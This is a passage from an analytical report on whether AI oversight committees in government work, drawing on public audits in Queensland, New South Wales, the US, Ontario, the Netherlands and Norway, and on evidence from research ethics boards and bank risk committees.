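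The vendor's staff dismissed about 95 per cent of what the software had flagged. That high rate is partly deliberate, because sending many doubtful images to people lets them check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. At the revenue office, about 23,000 of the remaining potential offences, or one in six, didn't lead to a fine. Similarly, the motoring site WhichCar reports, in an article about a New South Wales enforcement proposal, that human reviewers rejected more than 15 per cent of the seatbelt offences that AI had flagged.

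Each of these rejections may have spared a driver a wrong fine, so they count as oversight outcomes. But the figures don't show how many wrong fines got past all three reviewers. The auditors don't say how many of the 114,000 fines the revenue office withdrew, or how many drivers won in court. The number may not be small, since Western Australia, which uses similar cameras, withdrew over 2,000 incorrect fines out of more than 53,000, WhichCar reports. The Queensland figures also leave out any offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it didn't pass on.

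### Who deserves the credit

Reviewers rejected those photographs as part of their daily work. Queensland law requires an authorised officer to decide on an offence before a fine goes out, so at least one human check would exist even without any board. The programme goes further, with one reviewer at the vendor and two at the revenue office.

Several more of the controls come from the vendor's contract. It sets targets for how accurately the AI chooses photographs for human review, and imposes duties on privacy, security and data handling. Department staff review the targets with the vendor every quarter, and the revenue office attends. The department also checks every week whether the AI's results agree with human judgements. Tony Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told a parliamentary committee that this information then goes back into the model to improve its accuracy (Queensland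 Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). Contract managers and analysts run this whole process, from finding a fault to changing the system.

It is harder to tell how much the committees contributed. The auditors report that the board, the executive committees and the working groups met regularly and kept records of key decisions and actions. They give no example of a decision, don't list the members and don't say whether any of the groups could suspend the cameras. The board may have insisted on the weekly checks or on the second official at the revenue office, in which case it deserves much of the credit. But the audit is also consistent with the board only having received summaries of checks that other people had designed.

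A public account describes one decision by senior staff, on whether to blur embarrassing photographs. Drivers in Queensland and New South Wales had complained about fines that arrived with a picture of a woman's underwear. The portal where Queensland officials review images has a blurring tool, but executives of the reviewing unit chose not to use it because they thought altered images might weaken public confidence in the evidence. The state's privacy regulator replied that blurring part of a picture doesn't make it weaker proof of an offence. IIS Partners advised the executives to reconsider and to record their reasons whatever they decided. Senior staff therefore did use authority over the system, though it isn't clear whether they did so in a committee.

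### The assessment that neither system had

The ethical risk assessment is the fairest test of the committees, because both systems were in the same department and subject to the same policy. After a year, the camera programme, with its three kinds of committee, had done no better on it than QChat, which had no committee.

The department had some excuse, because both systems were older than the policy and the customer services department had never said whether its assessment form should apply to AI already in use. Some departments also found the form too complex for simple systems. The cameras were closer to compliance than QChat. Their privacy assessments had touched on discrimination and accountability as well as privacy and storage, while QChat's security assessment covered only some ethical questions.

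But even the privacy assessments ran late. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2022) and IIS Partners finished the first that February, three months after the fines had started. That assessment recommended a review within a year and a further assessment, which IIS Partners finished more than two years later, in May 2024.

The committees met regularly but missed a requirement for a whole year. One likely reason is that the duty fell to the department, while the committees oversaw the camera programme. The department had neither its own AI policy nor an AI inventory. Nobody was responsible for listing its AI systems and checking which ones lacked an assessment, so the camera board would have considered the matter only if someone happened to put it on the agenda. The tax office in the previous section had the same gap between its list of models and its register of assessments.

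The department accepted the audit's recommendations. It promised to assess both systems by 31 December 2025 and to set up central tracking of all its AI and of every mandatory assessment, with its Audit and Risk Committee following progress. The treasury told the auditors it has a simpler process, in which the owner of a new AI system completes the state's assessment form and the chief information officer endorses it before the treasury starts using the system. This process makes two named people responsible and needs no committee, but the auditors didn't test how well it works.

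### "Well positioned" or inadequate?

The auditors assessed the camera committees differently in their report and at a later hearing, so both supporters and critics of committees could quote them. In the report, they called the arrangements "well positioned" to oversee ethical risks, but added that the department still had to confirm this. Five weeks later, on 29 October 2025, Auditor-General Rachel Vagg discussed the cameras with the parliamentary committee and said the department had not "established adequate governance arrangements over this system".

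The two statements may be compatible. A board with minutes and named risk owners is well placed to oversee ethical risks, but its oversight is still inadequate if nobody has identified those risks. Vagg mentioned the missing assessment in the same sentence, which supports this reading. In its report's overall conclusion, the Queensland Audit Office found that the department was "not effectively identifying and managing aspects of ethical risks" in either system, which is also harsher than "well positioned" suggests. But Vagg may have compressed a nine-page chapter too much for a short speech. None of the politicians at the hearing asked about the difference.

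### The wrong points for 1,842 drivers

By the time of the audit, there had been one serious mistake in the camera programme. In Queensland, a driver who commits a second seatbelt offence within a year can receive double demerit points. When the unbelted person is a passenger, the law doubles the driver's points only if the passenger is under 16. Until November 2021, police officers enforced the seatbelt rules at the roadside, where they could establish a passenger's age. Then cameras took over part of the work, and the system began wrongly doubling points for some passenger offences.

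The fault lasted 22 months, until 31 August 2023, according to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023). By the department's first count, it affected 1,842 people. When the government announced the error, 121 of them were serving suspensions, and another 505 had already served one they should not have received.

The Information Age headline *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* is misleading. The minister said that the system had recorded every offence correctly and that the fines were right. The mistake was in assigning demerit points for the offences, after the AI and the human reviewers had checked the photographs.

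This explains why human review didn't help. A reviewer could judge every seatbelt correctly and never learn how many points the driver received. Neither a fourth person looking at the same photograph nor the weekly checks of the AI against human judgement would have caught the error, because catching it required different information. Staff found the fault when they analysed the offences the system had issued, and the department says it fixed the problem at once.

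It would be unfair to count this as a failure of the present committees, because the audit doesn't give the date they started work. The government also hasn't credited any committee with the discovery in its statements. Bailey (2023), in *Camera Detected Offence Program*, told parliament as transport minister that the department had appointed the firm Pinnacle QM to lead an independent review, which should finish within months. The government doesn't appear to have published the findings, so there is still no public explanation of why the error went unnoticed for 22 months. The 2025 audit report doesn't mention the episode.

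James Lister, who chaired the October 2025 hearing, described a similar problem. Some of his constituents had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt and kept a doctor's letter in the car, which had always satisfied the police. After the cameras arrived, they received infringement notices, and the authorities now wanted a new form instead of the letter. This account is anecdotal, and Vagg referred the details to the department. But like the error with the points, the problem arose because a camera had replaced a conversation between a police officer and the people in the car. A full ethical risk assessment asks how people can challenge a decision, so it might well have identified the problem with the doctors' letters. It is less clear that it would have exposed the mistake in the points.

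### The same kind of camera under a central committee

New South Wales also uses AI to enforce its seatbelt laws but, unlike Queensland, has a central committee that reviews risky AI from across the government. Digital NSW's *Strategy Overview* dates this AI Review Committee to April 2021 and describes it as Australia's first.

The NSW AI Review Committee's 12 members are mostly outside experts in fields such as law, data science, privacy and security, and the chair is Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* explains that agencies must refer any system they have rated as high or critical risk under the state's assessment framework. The committee advises the agency, which makes the decision. The threshold for referral may have risen since 2024, when the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* put it at "mid-range or higher",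 although the state may also have changed its rating scale.

The committee's early record suggests it had more influence than its advisory role implies. Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that it passed a dozen assessments of high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, and that all of them needed changes first. This is better evidence than a count of meetings because it shows that the review changed projects. But it doesn't show how much risk the committee removed, since a reworded privacy notice and a redesigned model would both count as changes.

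Seatbelt enforcement was one of the first projects it reviewed. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* summarises a case study of the system from the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). No human sees most of the images, and the system promptly deletes those that show no offence. It crops and pixelates the images it passes on. At least three people consider each potential offence before a driver gets a fine.

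Queensland's safeguards are nearly identical to those in New South Wales, even though no central committee reviewed them. Its cameras also delete images quickly once the system has ruled out an offence. The vendor's staff see cropped pictures, and at least three people check a photograph before a fine. The New South Wales committee may have added little that a sensible transport agency wouldn't have done anyway. Or its advice may have shaped a design that Queensland then copied, in which case the committee helped drivers in both states. Pixelation is one visible difference, given what Queensland's executives decided about their blurring tool, but IDM doesn't attribute it to the committee's advice.

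A central committee doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews older systems. The same 2026 audit (covered in the next section) found projects in New South Wales that had not been assessed because they were older than the state's framework. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that the state's revenue agency had not revisited its risk assessments for one debt-recovery system since 2023, and that auditors told it to document its AI risks.

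### Why three systems can't isolate the effect of committees

The cameras differ from QChat in more than their committees. They can lead to fines and lost licences, so they attract legislation, press coverage and complaints. Those pressures would lead a department to write a strict contract, hire reviewers and set up a board. If so, the cameras would have both committees and good controls even if the committees contributed nothing. The cameras had also been running for more than two years when QChat launched, and the transport department holds the cameras' contract but only subscribes to QChat. The tasks differ too, since a reviewer can check a photograph against a clear rule, while QChat's users may ask it for almost anything.

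The scoring also favoured the cameras. One of the auditors' criteria was whether the department had governance structures to oversee its AI effectively. A board that meets and keeps minutes counts towards that criterion whether or not it has changed anything, so the cameras did better partly just for having committees. The auditors stated that they had not assessed whether either system was ethical.

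Darren Brown, the assistant auditor-general, told the hearing that Queensland had no complete register of its AI, so the audit office looked for places where it could see AI in use. It chose the transport department because the camera programme and the chatbot had both been running long enough for the new policy to have reached them, not because it wanted to test committees.

New South Wales adds a third system to the comparison, but its state, agencies and kind of committee also differ. A better comparison would count wrongful fines and suspensions under similar camera programmes with and without a board, or under one programme before and after it gained a board. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) comes closer to measuring results, because it examines whether that state's phone and seatbelt cameras contribute to road safety. But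 cameras could succeed or fail at making roads safer whether the committee overseeing them was excellent or useless.

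## Do audits elsewhere show the same pattern, and how much can audits prove?

Auditors in the United States, New South Wales, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway have also looked at how public bodies govern their AI. Where they found oversight bodies, they usually also found unfinished checks, much as auditors did at the Australian tax office and Queensland's transport department. It is hard to find a case where auditors credited a committee with discovering a fault in an AI system or stopping one. Auditors also rarely count the people a system has harmed, which limits what their audits can prove.

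### Homeland Security's unfinished reviews

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security published an audit of the department's AI governance on 30 January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The department had a chief AI officer, an AI Task Force and several working groups. The inspector general praised these steps but listed 20 areas where it needed to improve, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The department agreed with the findings.

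The DHS AI Task Force had not finished important updates to the department's AI strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The department's framework for managing AI risks was also incomplete, and the inspector general asked the AI Policy Working Group to write a full one.

The gaps at two permanent offices were more serious, because those offices were responsible for checking the systems themselves. The Privacy Office conducts privacy compliance reviews, which assess whether a programme follows privacy law and the department's policies. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the office had no formal process for prioritising these reviews or following them through. It also had no reliable way to tell which reviews the department's documents required.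 An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted but not finished a framework for assessing AI's risks to people's rights, and it had no formal process for overseeing systems already in use.

The inspector general gave two main reasons. The department had adopted its AI strategy in 2020 without a plan to carry it out, and the privacy and civil rights offices were short of resources. Neither reason implies that the department had too many committees. But even if the task force and the working group had finished all their documents, the Privacy Office would still have had no way to track its reviews.

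The department's AI inventory had problems too. Staff had documented 13 use cases at least a year late. GAO had recommended in February 2024 that the department verify the accuracy of its entries, but the inspector general still found no formal process for doing so.

The inspector general didn't propose abolishing any of the groups, and gave much of the unfinished work back to them. That makes sense if they lacked deadlines and staff, but less so if they were the wrong people for the job, which is hard to judge from a list of missing documents. The audit also warned of a greater risk to people's safety and rights, which is different from finding that a particular system had harmed someone.

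### Ten agencies in New South Wales

The Audit Office of NSW examined AI governance at ten agencies in 2026. All ten kept an AI inventory, but four listed only the systems that had been through the state's formal assessment. Managers relying on those four inventories would therefore miss the unassessed systems, which probably need the most attention.

Half of the agencies had not fully built AI risks into their existing governance, and only half had their own AI policy. All ten had considered who was accountable for AI, and eight had considered training. Seven regularly reported on AI to senior managers or governance bodies, while the other three reported only project by project. Only four had considered changes to their IT policies, such as stricter testing before and after launch, and only one had considered changes to procurement, which state rules didn't require. Agencies had made more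 progress on assigning responsibility than on changing how staff buy and test AI.

The auditors sampled 15 projects. Agencies had completed the state's assessment for 13 of them, and the other two predated the state's assessment. Four of the 15 lacked a cyber risk assessment.

This is a far better record than that of the Australian tax office, which had assessed 11 of 43 models, but 15 is a small sample. Even if the auditors had drawn the projects at random, the true share could plausibly be from 62 to 96 per cent. The sample may also make the agencies' record look better than it is, because an auditor who picks projects from a register that lists only assessed systems will not find any unassessed ones.

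The same auditors say that the transport agency developed the privacy controls for the state's seatbelt cameras with its own lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner. They credit none of the controls to the AI Review Committee. Modelling by Monash University researchers suggested that the cameras would prevent 17 to 26 deaths over five years, but nobody has estimated how much of this benefit depends on the committee.

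### Ontario's reviewers found the errors

The Canadian province of Ontario has a more elaborate approval process. A ministry that wants to use AI fills in a workbook on the system's purpose and risks. The AI Executive Steering Committee, established in December 2024, reviews the workbook and endorses the project. The Information Technology Executive Leadership Council then approves it. But the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that nobody had settled who should follow up on a project after its endorsement, or by when. Without follow-up, a committee can't learn whether its advice was good.

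The committee also sees only what ministries propose, and staff didn't need to write a proposal before opening an AI website. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 government employees visited about 400 AI websites, and Microsoft's security software gave 244 of these sites a low safety score. The ministry in charge of AI says it has blocked high-risk sites since the audit, though the auditors haven't yet checked this.

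The audit's most useful evidence comes from a purchase in which the auditors describe no role for the steering committee. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, wanted a list of approved "AI scribes", which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. It consulted the health ministry and two health organisations, and gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Medical professionals then compared the scribes' notes with what was said.

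Across two tests, the notes from all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario later approved contained errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included made-up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. In at least one of the two tests, 17 systems left out important details about the patient's mental health.

These findings had little effect because of the scoring. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4 per cent, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion in the scored stage, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still win approval.

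The medical reviewers had the right information and spotted the faults, so a second panel listening to the same recordings would have added little. They needed a rule that a serious error disqualifies a bid. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, although it rejected the auditors' advice to give security, bias and accuracy more weight. England's health service has a rule for the same kind of product, telling hospitals and doctors to use only scribes that vendors have registered as medical devices.

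Even this evidence doesn't show that patients were harmed. The tests used two simulated conversations, and under guidelines, doctors should check the notes before relying on them. The auditors don't report how many doctors do so, or how many wrong drugs have ended up in real patients' files.

The steering committee may have had a better chance to act on another system, which uses facial recognition to verify people's identities online. In its 2022 test report, the vendor called its group of 214 people "too small", and the group didn't represent the population well. By November 2025 the ministry had neither challenged the vendor's testing nor planned any of its own. The auditors don't say whether the committee saw the test report. The ministry has since said it is introducing the system in phases, with more diverse testers and an in-person alternative.

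### A council with a vote at the FBI

The FBI's AI Ethics Council has more power than most of the bodies covered so far. A team that wants to take an AI project beyond research must submit a form on the project's benefits and risks, meet the council and win a majority vote. If the team can't satisfy the council, it must revise its plans or retire the project.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the council approved 20 use cases from January 2022 to July 2024, taking an average of 40 days each. Another 17 were still pending in July 2024 and had waited 173 days on average, the longest for 302. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the first excludes cases that were still pending. But the council had approved only one use case in 2024, so approvals had slowed.

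The FBI had paused most reviews that year because new federal rules were changing what the council had to check. Critics of committees could fairly say that when a vote is mandatory, any pause creates a backlog. Supporters could reply that the rules caused the pause and that the council had been reasonably quick before it. The workload has grown since then, with the FBI listing 50 AI use cases in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, more than double its previous number, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*.

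The auditors don't say how many projects the council rejected or changed, and they say they didn't review its process comprehensively. Congress had asked them to identify barriers to faster AI adoption, so they measured how long projects waited but didn't determine whether the council found any problems in that time.

### Dutch and Norwegian audits of the systems themselves

The Dutch auditors started from the algorithms and checked whether each one met a set of basic requirements, which they had to write themselves in 2021 because the government had none. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covers both simple and complex systems. One of the three that passed decides whether some applicants are medically fit to drive, so even a system with serious consequences could meet strict requirements.

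The police hadn't checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data couldn't verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on how to divide responsibilities with the supplier. A committee might have noticed this omission, but a lawyer reading the contract might have noticed it too.

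Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a wider survey, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. They had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the AI was meeting expectations.

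The number of cancelled systems is a poor measure of oversight because organisations also cancel systems that work. The organisations in the survey had stopped using 141 systems, but said that 82 of them had performed as well as expected or better. Some ended because nobody had the capacity to develop them further.

Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that organisations assess their own risks and have an incentive to call a system minimal-risk, because that spares them further requirements. For the same reason, a system may never reach a board that reviews only high-risk AI.

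The National Audit Office of Norway was more concerned with coordination. It surveyed about 200 agencies and studied four projects closely for *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). It found that agencies followed ethical principles to varying degrees and that the government coordinated its AI work inadequately. Its overall verdict was "unsatisfactory", the mildest of its three grades of criticism. It also criticised the government for doing too little to help agencies adopt AI.

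The table sets out what these audits cover.

| Audit | Oversight bodies in place | Checks completed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security, 2025 | Task force, several working groups, chief AI officer | Several privacy reviews incomplete; civil rights framework still a draft | No reported count of harm |
| FBI, 2024 | Ethics council with a binding vote | 20 use cases approved, 17 waiting | Waiting times |
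| New South Wales, 2026 | AI Review Committee for the whole state; varied arrangements within agencies | 13 of 15 projects assessed; 11 of 15 had a cyber risk assessment | Early signs that seatbelt cameras improve compliance |
| Ontario, 2026 | Steering committee and IT leadership council | 15 of 20 approved scribe vendors supplied privacy and threat assessments | Errors in test notes from all 20 vendors |
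| Netherlands, 2022 | Not the subject | 3 of 9 algorithms met every basic requirement | No count of harm |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Not the subject | Risks weighed for fewer than half of 433 systems | Organisations' own opinions of performance |
| Norway, 2024 | A ministry that coordinates AI policy | Ethical principles followed to varying degrees | A grade for the seriousness of the weaknesses |

### Why committees turn up beside failures

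The audits in the table can't show that committees don't work or that they get in the way, partly because of how auditors decide where to look. The New South Wales auditors picked agencies with the most AI or the most to gain from it. Norway's auditors chose their four projects partly for the complexity of the models and their use of personal data. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers nine algorithms selected through a risk analysis. This is a sensible way to spend an audit budget, but agencies with a lot of risky AI are also the ones most likely to have set up a committee.

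An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a country has 100 agencies, and half of them use AI heavily. Most of the heavy users have a committee, and most of the light users don't. Suppose also that committees cut the chance of a serious fault by a third.

| Agencies with a serious fault | With a committee | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI | 16 of 40 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
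| Light users of AI | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| All agencies | 17 of 50 (34%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

Committees reduce faults among both heavy and light users, yet agencies with a committee look worse overall. If auditors visit only the 50 heavy users, they will find 22 serious faults, 16 of them in agencies with a committee. A newspaper could truthfully report that nearly three-quarters of the failing agencies had a committee.

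The bias can also make committees look more effective than they are. As with Queensland's cameras, whatever leads an agency to set up a committee may also lead it to put good controls in place.

The auditors' criteria are also a problem, because every strategy, charter and deadline gives auditors something else to check. Auditors faulted Homeland Security for not carrying out its 2020 strategy. A department without a strategy couldn't have failed in that way, though a good auditor would criticise it for having none.

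One of the Ontario auditors' nine criteria favoured committees, as one did in Queensland. It called for a clearly defined governance structure to monitor compliance, so citing a good result on it as evidence that governance structures improve governance would be circular.

Timing also limits what audits can prove. The vendor tested Ontario's identity system in 2022 and 2023, before the steering committee existed. The committee can't be blamed for the poor tests, although it had most of a year to ask about them before the auditors finished. Audits usually record when a committee first met and the state of the checks some time later, but seldom their state beforehand.

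Audits can still refute the claim that setting up an oversight body is enough, because one department with a task force and many incomplete reviews is a counterexample, however the auditors chose it. Audits are also good at finding where oversight failed, as with the scoring rules in Ontario. They can't show how many faults an average committee prevents, or whether Homeland Security would have done better without its working groups.

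### The auditors' case for formal structures

Most auditors still want formal governance, even though they have seen many technology projects fail. The National Audit Office makes the British case for it in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which is addressed to audit and risk assurance committees. Most UK public bodies already have these committees.

The guide recommends early scrutiny and disciplined governance to counter optimism bias, the tendency of a project's backers to expect too much from it. Optimism bias is probably the best reason to involve outsiders. People who have spent a year on a pilot will struggle to see it as a failure, and pilots can gradually enter everyday use before anyone has added proper controls. The National Audit Office therefore suggests that committees ask how the organisation will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot,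 and what evidence it will use.

A second argument is about scale. The guide says complex programmes across government need clear accountabilities and supporting governance arrangements. Someone also has to know about all the AI the organisation is testing, including AI built into ordinary office software. An individual project manager can't easily see what is being tested across the whole organisation.

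The guide doesn't make this argument directly, but formal structures may be useful even where the committee itself notices very little, because registers, minutes and signed assessments let outsiders find mistakes. The Australian auditors could count the tax office's missing assessments only because the office had a list of the models and a rule requiring assessments.

These reasons support scrutiny, records and clear responsibility more strongly than they support another committee. Many of the guide's questions could go to one accountable official, and one question is whether a senior leader on the executive committee understands both the business and the technology. The guide also acknowledges that AI may save minutes on single tasks without speeding up the whole process, especially where the work still has to go through approvals or governance.

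The guide's evidence also has limits. It draws on the National Audit Office's own findings, the government's AI Playbook and lessons from earlier digital programmes. Those lessons deserve respect, but they come largely from the kind of audit whose weaknesses the previous section described. Even if weak governance appears in most failed projects, we still need to know how often it appears in successful ones.

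### A study that could tell

A better test would introduce review boards at different times in similar agencies and record errors throughout. Suppose 24 agencies use AI to screen claims, and none has a board. The organisers draw lots to decide the order in which agencies get one. Six agencies get a board after six months, and six more every six months after that, so all 24 have one after two years. The study then continues for another six months.

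In each half-year, independent caseworkers re-examine 400 randomly chosen claims at every agency, without knowing whether it has a board yet. They must include claims that the AI let through as well as those it flagged. The organisers then calculate

effect = (change in error rate where a board has just started) − (change where agencies are still waiting).

Suppose errors fall from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent in agencies with new boards, and from 5.0 to 4.6 per cent in the agencies still waiting for them, perhaps because a supplier has improved its model. Only 0.8 points of the 1.2-point fall can then be attributed to the boards. The lottery matters because without it the keenest agencies would get boards first, and they might have improved anyway.

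The study would need 48,000 re-examinations. At half an hour each, these would take about six full-time caseworkers two and a half years. That is expensive for a study, but modest compared with running boards across a whole government for years without knowing what effect they have.

Counting errors alone wouldn't be enough, so the organisers should also record how long each fault took to correct, how many staff hours the board used and how long it delayed launches. Since a new board usually brings extra staff and attention, some agencies should receive the same number of extra hours for a named official instead of a board. Otherwise, the organisers might credit the board with improvements that anyone could have made with more time.

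Even this design has weaknesses. Twenty-four agencies may be too few to detect a small effect, and a sample of 400 claims could easily miss a rare disaster. Staff in waiting agencies may copy the boards' ideas, which would make the boards look less useful than they are.

It is also too late to run the study in this form in the United States, because every large agency had to convene a board by the same deadline in 2024, which left none to serve as a comparison. But researchers could still randomly choose which boards first get error rates broken down by type of claimant, and which first get the power to suspend a system.

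## What do committees achieve in research ethics, banking and hospitals?

Research ethics and banking had oversight committees long before AI did, so researchers have had more time to study what those committees achieve. Ethics boards can refuse to let a study begin, a power few AI bodies have over a system. In banking, a law required some banks but not others to set up a risk committee, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups. Audits of AI lack such a comparison. Hospitals are closest in subject because some of their committees oversee AI, but there is the least evidence about what those committees achieve.

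### Fifty years of ethics boards

In the United States, researchers generally can't begin research on people until an institutional review board (IRB) approves it, so an IRB has much more power over decisions than an advisory panel. Congress made these boards a condition of federal health research grants in 1974. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that the government's health service had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for almost 30 years while it studied the disease.

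It is hard to say how well the boards work. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Office for Human Research Protections, had not assessed whether the boards protect participants. Federal bodies and others had been recommending such an assessment since the late 1990s.

It is hard to tell how well research ethics boards protect participants, partly because nobody has agreed on what to measure. GAO cites four systematic reviews, of published research or of instruments for rating boards, which point to a lack of validated measures of protection. A board's contribution is also hard to separate from everyone else's. If a trial ends without an injury, the board may have insisted on an extra safety check, or the doctor running the trial may have been careful.

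The health department once considered a national database of injuries and other adverse events that officials thought could help compare boards. It dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be a valid measure. Their doubt was reasonable, since a board that reviews cancer drugs would look far more dangerous than one that reviews questionnaires.

Inspectors check whether ethics boards follow the rules. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, and 4 per cent found problems serious enough for official action. In its letters to those boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged only seven inspections a year, and 52 per cent of its routine ones found some breach by the board. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the FDA's counts only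 the most serious category. Neither agency's figures show how many participants came to harm, so after half a century the official evidence on ethics boards is still about oversight activity.

### What the boards notice

Lidz and colleagues observed 20 research ethics panels at ten large medical institutions as they conducted 104 reviews. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a 2016 commentary, summarises their results. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 per cent of cases. But half of the reviews didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits. Of the reviews of studies that carried more than minimal risk, 21 per cent didn't address ways to reduce that risk.

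Some members may have dealt with these questions before the meeting, so a lack of discussion doesn't prove that nobody had considered them. The study also didn't follow participants to see whether the undiscussed risks harmed them. Still, it suggests that a board with real power can give much of its attention to the document that is easiest to edit, and an AI committee could easily do the same with a privacy notice.

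In an undercover investigation reported in 2009, GAO tested whether ethics boards would detect a fake study. It invented a medical device, wrote a study protocol for it and contacted three independent boards, meaning boards with no ties to the institutions that run or sponsor research. One approved the protocol. That board agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate. But the method avoids the usual problem of not knowing what a committee missed, because the investigators planted the fault themselves. GAO's 2023 report lists mock protocols as a possible measure of a board's quality. Someone could test AI committees the same way, by submitting a file on an invented benefits model whose error rates for one group are plainly unacceptable and counting how many committees notice.

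### Fourteen boards and one study

When several institutions take part in the same study, each one's board may review it separately. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes how 14 boards handled a single project on improving care, which 13 of them reviewed independently. Twelve boards used an expedited process, while two reviewed the project at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to obtain documented consent from participants.

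The boards reviewed the same project, so differences in its design can't explain their disagreement, though local circumstances might explain some of it. The study doesn't establish which boards were right. It also covers only one project, which was about improving care and may have been harder to classify than an ordinary drug trial.

Boards took an average of 14 days to approve the project, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may have caused the delay. A board that recorded only its own turnaround time would report two weeks for a process that took about two months.

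Larger studies also find that the wait depends on more than the board's deliberations. In *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017) analysed 807 approved clinical trials at five University of California campuses and linked high workloads to longer approval times. The study covers only trials that won approval, and approval times alone can't show whether a faster board hired more staff or read less carefully.

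The federal government has since tried to remove the repetition. The National Institutes of Health said in a 2016 policy that it expected each multi-site study it funds to use a single review board, and from January 2020 a wider rule required this for most federally funded research at more than one US institution. Using one board should make decisions on the same study more consistent, but not necessarily better. If the 11 boards in Patel's study were right to require documented consent, a central board that agreed with the other three would have made the wrong decision for all 14 sites.

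The change doesn't guarantee speed either. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, by a critic of the boards, cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from the kickoff call to central approval was 216 days. The critic was replying to the commentator Tsan, who had argued that there was no evidence that the boards delay trials. The figure is evidence that research can wait a long time under a central board. But it includes any time researchers spent preparing their applications after the call, and it doesn't show how long separate boards would have taken to approve the same study.

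Institutions also lack a good way to judge the independent boards they now rely on. These boards reviewed 25 per cent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. Some policymakers worry that a board paid to review studies has a reason to approve them. The FDA took official action after 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 per cent of inspections overall. This is a modest difference in rule-following and only weak evidence about safety. The health department agreed with GAO's recommendation to bring experts together and look for ways to measure the boards' effectiveness.

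### Do banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

Banking has much better outcome data, because a listed bank's share price moves every trading day and regulators collect figures on its bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) used these data in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* to study 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks). Together they held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

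The study scored each bank's risk management every year with a six-part index. The averages below are for all banks and years in the study.

| Part of the index | Average |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| That officer has executive rank | 40.2% |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
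| The board's risk committee includes an independent director with financial experience | 30.7% |
| The committee meets more often than the average for all banks that year | 43.9% |

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combined the index's six parts into one score, giving the most weight to what they had in common. Four of the parts describe the chief risk officer and only two describe the committee. Neither of those two shows whether the bank has a separate risk committee, because the audit committee could be the one responsible for risk. The index therefore measures how senior the risk officer is and how expert and active the directors are, and doesn't compare banks that have a separate risk committee with banks that don't.

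Ellul and Yerramilli also had to estimate some of the pay figures. Companies must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the study assumed that a lower-paid risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth. If a bank had no risk officer, it used the finance chief's pay where possible. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that these assumptions make an effect harder to find.

The main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares during its worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. The average bank lost 4.7 per cent on such a day. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between banks, was associated with 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year. When each bank was compared with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2 per cent lower. For the average bank, these reductions would bring the loss on a bad day down from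 4.7 per cent to about 4.4 and 4.1 per cent respectively.

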